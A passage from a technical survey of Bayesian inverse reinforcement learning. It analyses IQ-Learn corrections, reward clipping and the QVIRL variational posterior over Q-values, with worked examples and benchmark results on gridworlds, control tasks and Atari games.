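IQ-Learn also has the bias that comes from squaring a reward calculated from a single next state. Kang describes a correction that trains a second function to predict the average next value, then subtracts $\gamma^2$ times the squared prediction error. In the example where moving from B succeeds 80% of the time, this subtracts 0.130 from the average square of 0.162 and leaves the correct 0.032. The method, GLADIUS, uses this correction in the Bellman equation for an action whose reward is already known. That reward, rather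 than a penalty, then fixes the level of the values.

### Turning a cloned policy into a reward

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, fit a policy $q(a|s)$ to the demonstrations first and then define the reward as

$$\tilde R(s,a) = \tau \log \frac{q(a|s)}{p(a|s)}$$

Here $p$ is a reference policy, usually uniform, and $\tau$ is a temperature. This expression keeps the policy part of the reward and drops the value part. It therefore equals the true reward up to potential shaping if the expert is soft-optimal and the fit is exact. In the two-room example with $\tau = 1$, staying in A and moving from B each have a reward of 0.38, and the other two actions each have a reward of −0.62.

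These rewards give every state a soft value of zero relative to the reference policy, so the method resembles using a value prior with zero variance. If the door out of B jams, staying in A and pushing the door both earn 0.38 per step. The agent is then indifferent between the two rooms, although the original rewards clearly favour A.

Watson and colleagues designed the reward for improving a cloned policy, not for measuring uncertainty. They use a network whose policy returns to the reference policy far from the data, so unfamiliar states have a reward of about zero. In familiar states, demonstrated actions have positive reward and other actions have negative reward. Further training with this reward encourages the agent to return to states the expert demonstrated. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used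 the method to improve a large pretrained robot policy called pi-0.5. The method maintained or improved performance on six simulated manipulation tasks and reached at least 90% success on five.

Both studies compute one reward and keep it fixed. Watson and colleagues use the term "pseudo-posterior" for a distribution over actions, not rewards. Sampling several cloned policies from a posterior over network weights would produce several rewards, but they would differ only in the policy part. All would still assign zero value to every state, so their spread would leave out the uncertainty that demonstrations can't remove.

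### What clipping does to the rewards

In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also fit the policy before the values. They train a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action in small steps. Through training, the policy learns how an action's log-probability changes as the action changes. For a soft-optimal expert with a uniform reference policy, this slope is proportional to the slope of the Q-function, so it determines $Q$ up to an unknown offset in each state.

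A second network learns the offsets by minimizing the squared implied rewards. This penalty has the same Gaussian interpretation as IQ-Learn's, and an additional penalty on the offsets acts as a prior on values. The differences between actions are already fixed at this stage, so penalizing the rewards can't distort the policy as it does in IQ-Learn.

In the last stage, a reward network learns to predict $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, which the program first clips to between $-c$ and $c$ and then normalises. The normalisation does little harm because the program subtracts the same mean from the target and the prediction and divides both by the same standard deviation. The mean therefore cancels, and the division only rescales the error.

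Clipping, however, changes the reward without changing the Q-function it came from, so the two no longer satisfy the Bellman equation. Under the optimal version of the operator, rewards of 1, −0.9, 0.1 and 2 explained the expert's behaviour in the two rooms. Clipping them at 1 lowers the reward for leaving B from 2 to 1. Planning with the clipped rewards widens the gap between the Q-values in A from 1 to 1.9, and a Boltzmann expert with $\beta = 1$ would leave A 13% of the time instead of 27%.

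In a random environment, clipping also prevents errors from averaging out. In the example with the unreliable move from B, the two targets are 0 and 0.9, and clipping them at 0.5 reduces their average from the correct 0.18 to 0.10.

Clipping keeps Q-functions that imply rewards beyond the limit and moves those rewards to the limit, whereas a hard limit in the prior would exclude those Q-functions and redistribute their probability among the rest. If a reward had a normal posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, clipping samples to the range from −1 to 1 would put 16% of the probability on exactly 1 and another 16% on exactly −1. Chen and colleagues list many of their settings but not the clipping threshold, so it is unclear how many targets clipping affected.

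The method took 0.4 to 1.9 hours per task, including training the diffusion policy, compared with 7 to 15 hours for IQ-Learn trained online. The correlation between the method's rewards and the true rewards averaged 0.77 over six tasks, compared with 0.53 for IQ-Learn.

### From one reward to a distribution

All of these methods return a single reward function rather than samples from a reward posterior. Training IQ-Learn repeatedly from different random starting points gives several rewards, but they aren't necessarily posterior samples. With tabular Q-values and data on every action in every state, the objective has one maximum, so every run that converges returns the same reward, even if the demonstrations leave a lot of uncertainty about it.

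Neural networks usually give different results in each training run, but the differences reflect the initial weights and data order as well as any real ambiguity. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each prediction, also produces a spread, but its size depends on a rate that the user sets. Comparing either spread with MCMC samples on a small problem would show whether it is about right.

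A Laplace approximation has a closer connection to the posterior. It places a normal distribution at the peak of the log density and sets its width from the curvature there. However, it becomes overconfident about the values when applied to IQ-Learn's objective, because the penalty grows with the data. In the two rooms with $\alpha = 0.5$, if the policy is known exactly, the reward for moving from A would have a standard deviation of 0.02 after 10,000 recorded decisions. Under a fixed prior with variance 1, the standard deviation is 0.87 regardless of the number of decisions.

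Counting each state-action pair once in the penalty, instead of once per visit, removes this error in a finite environment with known transitions. Maximizing the objective then gives the most probable reward under an ordinary Gaussian prior. Adding the log-determinant to the objective gives the density that a soft version of ValueWalk would sample.

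## A Gaussian posterior over Q-values

IQ-Learn finds a single Q-function. Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, instead fits a distribution over Q-functions by gradient descent. This distribution is a variational posterior, meaning that the user chooses a family of distributions in advance, here Gaussians, and training adjusts the parameters to approximate the true posterior. The inverse Bellman operator then converts the distribution over Q-values into one over rewards, so training requires no planning.

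### Means, spreads and correlations

For each state-action pair, a neural network produces a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, which is a short list of numbers (four in the experiments). A kernel $k$ turns the distance between two embeddings into a correlation. It is close to 1 for neighbouring embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The covariance of two Q-values is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Q(s,a),Q(s',a')\big) = \sigma(s,a)\,\sigma(s',a')\,k\big(e(s,a),e(s',a')\big)$$

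where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $e$ the embedding. The Q-values are jointly normal, and they form a Gaussian process when states are continuous.

The correlations are essential because demonstrations reveal differences between Q-values but not their overall level. Suppose two actions in a state have Q-values with means 10 and 9, and each has a standard deviation of 10 because the level is uncertain. With a correlation of 0.995, their difference has a standard deviation of only 1, so the model can predict that the expert usually takes the first action. If the Q-values were independent, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 14, and the model would give the two actions nearly equal probability. Shrinking both standard deviations would also fix the prediction, but it would understate the uncertainty about the level.

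Rewards have the same problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, if $Q(s,a)$ and the value of the next state each have a standard deviation of 10, the reward has a standard deviation of 1.4 when their correlation is 0.995 and 13.5 when it is zero.

These experiments use a radial basis function kernel, which never gives a negative correlation. The network therefore can't represent the belief that one Q-value is probably high if another is low. Such beliefs can arise when an expert accepts a gamble between two rooms, which shows only that their average value is high.

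### The maximum of several Gaussians

The inverse Bellman operator needs the largest Q-value in the next state, and the maximum of several normal variables is not normal. Sampling Q-values and taking the maximum of each draw is slow or makes the gradients noisy. QVIRL instead uses Clark's (1961) method from *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*.

For two jointly normal variables with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and covariance $c$, let

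$$a^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{a}$$

Here $a$ is the standard deviation of the difference. The maximum $M$ has the exact moments

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[M] &= \mu_1\Phi(\alpha) + \mu_2\Phi(-\alpha) + a\,\varphi(\alpha)\\
\mathbb{E}[M^2] &= (\mu_1^2+\sigma_1^2)\,\Phi(\alpha) + (\mu_2^2+\sigma_2^2)\,\Phi(-\alpha) + (\mu_1+\mu_2)\,a\,\varphi(\alpha)
\end{aligned}$$

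where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(\alpha)$ is the probability that the first variable is the larger one. Clark's method then treats $M$ as a normal variable with these moments. Its covariance with any other Q-value is a weighted average of the two original covariances, with weights $\Phi(\alpha)$ and $\Phi(-\alpha)$.

In room A of the two-room example, the Q-values have means of 10 for staying and 9 for moving. If both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.5, then $a = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. Staying is better with probability 0.841, and the expected maximum is $8.413 + 1.428 + 0.242 = 10.083$. The expected square of the maximum is 102.583, so its standard deviation is 0.954.

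The reward for staying is $Q(A,\text{stay}) - 0.9\,V(A)$. Its mean is $10 - 0.9 \times 10.083 = 0.925$. The covariance between $Q(A,\text{stay})$ and $V(A)$ is $0.841 \times 1 + 0.159 \times 0.5 = 0.921$, so the variance of the reward is $1 - 1.8 \times 0.921 + 0.81 \times 0.910 = 0.080$.

Bajgar and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, which replaces the maximum with the Q-value that has the highest mean. In room A, this amounts to assuming that staying is certainly better:

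| | Clark's method | Highest-mean rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of room A | 10.083 ± 0.954 | 10 ± 1 |
| Reward for staying | 0.925 ± 0.282 | 1 ± 0.1 |

The rule gets the value nearly right but makes the reward almost three times too certain. It never overestimates the mean of the next value, so it never underestimates the mean reward. The error is largest where the learner is very uncertain which action is best. If a state has five actions whose Q-values are independent, with equal means and a standard deviation of 1, the rule underestimates the mean of the next value by 1.16. In a nine-state gridworld, Bajgar and colleagues found a visible error in two states. They recommend the rule as a starting point for new implementations because it is easier to program and usually works well.

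Clark's method can also give wrong probabilities, even though its moments are exact for two actions. In the example, the reward for staying can never exceed a tenth of its Q-value, so the probability that it exceeds 1.25 is less than 1%. The normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts this probability at 12%. The true distribution has a long tail towards low rewards, which a Gaussian can't represent. Many of the reward posteriors in the nine-state gridworld were also skewed towards low rewards, although the value posteriors were close to normal.

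With more than two actions, the program takes the maximum of the first two Q-values, approximates it as normally distributed, compares it with the third, and so on. Hennig (2009) found in *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* that this approximation fits well if one variable dominates or all are similar. It fits badly if the true distribution has several peaks or is strongly asymmetric.

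*Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026) measures these errors in a different problem. A rover's wheel rests on the highest of several uncertain points on a terrain map, which makes the cost of a path uncertain. On 317 path segments, the median error in the mean cost was 0.19% with Clark's method and 2.3% when using only the point with the highest mean. The standard deviation was also accurate for single maxima, but over whole paths it was 3.5% to 6.1% too low at the median before correction, mainly because the method underestimated the dependence between maxima. QVIRL calculates covariances between state values in the same way and has no such correction, so it may underestimate the uncertainty of returns, which add up many rewards.

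### The likelihood and what the loss leaves out

Training also needs the probability of the expert's action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values. This integral has no exact formula. QVIRL uses an approximation from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*:

$$p(a|s) \approx \left(\sum_{a'} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta\,(\mu_a - \mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1 + 3\beta^2 s_{aa'}^2/\pi^2}}\right)\right)^{-1}$$

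Here $\mu_a$ is the mean Q-value of action $a$, and $s_{aa'}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two Q-values. For two actions, the formula comes from a standard approximation that divides the mean difference by a factor that grows with $s_{aa'}$. For more than two actions, Lu and colleagues rewrite the softmax in terms of pairwise comparisons and average each comparison separately.

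In room A with $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a 70.6% probability of staying. The exact average is 69.7%, and without uncertainty the probability would be 73.1%. With three or more actions, the probabilities don't always sum to one. For example, they sum to 0.976 when the mean Q-values are 2, 0 and 0 and only the last is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4. Lu and colleagues therefore rescale them, a step missing from QVIRL's published formula.

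The loss combines this likelihood with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the reward posterior $q_R$ and the reward prior $p_R$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log p(a|s) + \mathrm{KL}(q_R\,\|\,p_R)$$

The divergence is the average of $\log(q_R/p_R)$ under $q_R$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

This loss resembles the standard variational bound, but the standard bound averages the log-probability of each action over the posterior, while QVIRL takes the log of the average probability. In room A, the average log-probability is −0.407 and the log of the average is −0.361. *Direct Loss Minimization for Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Wei, Sheth and Khardon, 2020) argues for taking the log of the average when the goal is prediction, because a Bayesian predictor also averages over the posterior before its prediction is scored. In the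 paper's experiments, this method predicted as well as the standard bound or significantly better.

The change makes the posterior a less reliable measure of uncertainty. The true posterior maximizes the standard bound if the chosen family contains it. QVIRL's loss instead scores each decision as if the expert had drawn new Q-values for it, so the fit can represent randomness in the expert's choices as uncertainty about the Q-values.

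Suppose a task ends after one choice between two actions, whose rewards have independent normal priors with variance 1. The expert takes the better action 73.1% of the time, so with $\beta = 1$ the true difference in reward is 1. After 100 decisions, the correct posterior for this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.22, which keeps shrinking with more data. Under QVIRL's loss, the standard deviation never falls below 1.24, however much data there is, because a normal distribution with mean 1.21 and standard deviation 1.24 predicts the same 73.1% as a difference of exactly 1 and is closer to the prior.

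This calculation suggests that QVIRL will be underconfident when the data contain many decisions by an unreliable expert in the same states. With few decisions per state, the correct posterior is wide anyway, so the flaw matters less.

### How the reward prior enters

QVIRL works with Q-values and has a prior on rewards, but it needs no separate determinant. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, explain that a one-to-one change of variables leaves the KL divergence unchanged. Rewriting the posterior and the prior in terms of Q-values multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. The divergence between the reward distributions therefore equals the divergence between the corresponding Q-value distributions, provided the prior over Q-values includes its determinant.

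The determinant is still present inside the reward covariance. If the greedy policy is certain, the rewards are $(I-\gamma\bar P)\,Q$ and their covariance is $\Sigma_R = (I-\gamma\bar P)\,\Sigma_Q\,(I-\gamma\bar P)^\top$. The formula for the divergence between two Gaussians contains

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma_R = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma_Q - \log\det(I-\gamma\bar P)$$

The last term is the correction that ValueWalk adds explicitly.

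The argument holds only approximately when the greedy policy is uncertain. The highest-mean rule uses the determinant of only one policy. Clark's method replaces the skewed reward distribution with a Gaussian that no longer corresponds exactly to the distribution over Q-values. Among all distributions with the same means and covariances, the Gaussian has the smallest divergence from a Gaussian prior, so even with exact moments the method tends to understate the posterior's divergence from the prior, most of all where the best action is unclear.

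In a finite environment, the program computes the divergence over all rewards at once. If the reward depends only on the state, the program models state values instead of Q-values, because the reward covariance would otherwise have no inverse. In a continuous environment, it can compare the two distributions only on batches of points. These points come from the demonstrations and, ideally, from the learner's own attempts at the task. Without those attempts, training constrains the posterior only where the expert went.

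*Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the full divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum of their divergences on finite sets of points. The divergence on a batch can therefore underestimate the full divergence but not overestimate it. Burt and colleagues tested the effect of using batches on regression problems with known answers, and every method that used them overfitted to some degree.

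The full divergence can even be infinite. If the posterior has the same kernel as the prior but half its variance, each additional point adds 0.097 to the divergence, so it grows without limit. QVIRL avoids this by dividing each batch's divergence by the number of points and multiplying the result by a weight $\lambda$.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is fixed, each batch of demonstrations adds another contribution from the prior, so the prior's total weight grows with the data, much as in IQ-Learn. To prevent this, the user would have to make $\lambda$ inversely proportional to the number of recorded decisions.

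The prior can also change during training. For two control tasks, Lunar Lander and Highway, Bajgar and colleagues chose a Gaussian process prior with a mean reward of −1. They used the expert's trajectories to set the initial distance over which rewards are similar, then optimised this distance and the prior's overall spread together with the network. The optimiser can then reduce the divergence by moving the prior towards the posterior. The final prior therefore depends partly on the data and no longer represents what the user believed beforehand.

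### Gridworlds with reference samples

Bajgar and colleagues first tested QVIRL on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds. They drew each state's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and gave the learner the same distribution as its prior. The agent could move in four directions or stay, with a 10% chance of a random action. Using five short demonstrations at $\beta = 2$, they compared QVIRL with 5,000 ValueWalk samples and with AVRIL, an earlier variational method by Chan and van der Schaar. Bajgar and colleagues tuned AVRIL on ten other gridworlds to match ValueWalk as closely as possible.

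| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 |
| Wasserstein distance from ValueWalk's rewards | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Total variation distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

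The interval results show that AVRIL is badly overconfident and QVIRL is not. They provide little evidence of how much QVIRL learned, because the prior was correct. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also cover the true reward 90% of the time. Its log density would average −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's, because at most 25 decisions reveal little about 64 rewards.

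Comparison with ValueWalk's samples is a stricter test. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. QVIRL's distance of 0.486 is about a sixth of the prior's standard deviation, while AVRIL's is more than half. QVIRL's predicted policy is less close to ValueWalk's. Matching it would require moving 21% of the probability to other actions on average, not much less than the 25% for AVRIL.

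A posterior can also help a learner act cautiously. In a small illustration, a shortcut to the goal crossed an unexplored square, and the single demonstration went around that square. A learner planning with the mean reward would take the shortcut, which had a Q-value of 8.0 compared with 5.2 for the detour. When the learner instead used the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's Q-value dropped to 2.7 and the detour became better.

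For the 100 gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues derived two policies from each method. One maximised the average return over the method's posterior. The other maximised the average of the worst 10% of returns, a measure called conditional value at risk. They then scored both policies under the true reward and under ValueWalk's posterior, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100 under the true reward:

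| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

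On the true reward, QVIRL comes within five points of ValueWalk when both maximise average return. QVIRL's cautious policy loses 17 points of average return under the posterior and gains only 0.7 in the worst cases, well within the margin of error, while ValueWalk's loses 4 and gains 2. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less faithfully than its mean. The scores in the last two columns come from ValueWalk's own samples, which gives ValueWalk an advantage, but QVIRL's cautious policy still sacrifices a lot of average return for little added safety.

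The best policy for the true reward does badly in the worst cases because it crosses squares that the demonstrations never covered. It depends on the rewards of those squares, which no learner knows.

QVIRL had the correct $\beta$ in these tests. In a separate experiment with 30 random seeds, Bajgar and colleagues trained it with correct and incorrect values. Slightly underestimating the expert's reliability was safer than overestimating it, and gave the best results when there were few demonstrations.

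### From lunar landings to raw pixels

Outside small gridworlds, there are no exact samples to compare against, so the remaining tests measure behaviour instead of rewards. On Lunar Lander and on Highway, a simulated drive through traffic, QVIRL reached expert-like returns with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, IQ-Learn and behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to the expert's choices. QVIRL's results also varied less over ten runs. The other methods caught up at 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander and three on Highway. QVIRL predicted unseen expert actions well from a single demonstration, while the other methods initially overfitted.

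Each run took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core, whereas ValueWalk had needed hours for its control tasks.

The largest test used two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders. The network took the last four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels, as input and learned from 20 demonstrations per game. Training on a graphics card took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders.

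| Method | Pong return | Pong log-probability | Space Invaders return | Space Invaders log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL's returns are statistically indistinguishable from IQ-Learn's. Its log-probabilities for unseen expert actions are much better than the other methods' but still poor. Both games have six actions, so if these figures are averages per action, as their size suggests, uniform guessing would score −1.79, which is better than QVIRL, even though QVIRL plays well. In Pong, several actions have the same effect, so the expert's choice between them is nearly arbitrary. A model that confidently picks a different one gets a very low log-probability but loses no points in the game.

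The prior for these games required a lot of manual design. Its kernel compares small patches of the image, the movement between frames, the brightness of larger regions and individual pixels. Bajgar and colleagues chose the weights of these four parts separately for each game, described by hand which actions resemble each other, and kept the kernel fixed during training. Since demonstrations never correct the prior's assumptions about the level of the values, these choices affect the inferred rewards even where the policy is accurate. The experiment doesn't measure those rewards.

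Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian method for this problem to train from raw pixels. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) also inferred reward posteriors for Atari games. Its method first trained a network to compress the images into a few features, then inferred the reward from rankings of demonstrations. QVIRL trains the image network together with the posterior and learns from the expert's actions alone.

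### Choosing the next demonstration

Bajgar and colleagues also tested QVIRL in active learning. In the random gridworlds, the learner could request up to 30 five-step demonstrations and chose starting points expected to reveal the most about the reward. It improved almost as fast with QVIRL as with ValueWalk, but with AVRIL it stopped improving after about ten requests. The rule for choosing starting points needs a distribution over Q-values, which AVRIL doesn't provide, so Bajgar and colleagues had to sample rewards from AVRIL's posterior and plan for each one.

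On Lunar Lander, the learner started with one full demonstration and repeatedly chose among 100 candidate states for the next ten-step segment. Bajgar and colleagues tested two rules for this choice, one meant to gain the most information about the reward and the other to reduce the risk that the learner's policy falls far short of the best one. Over ten runs, both substantially outperformed random choice, the only alternative in this test.
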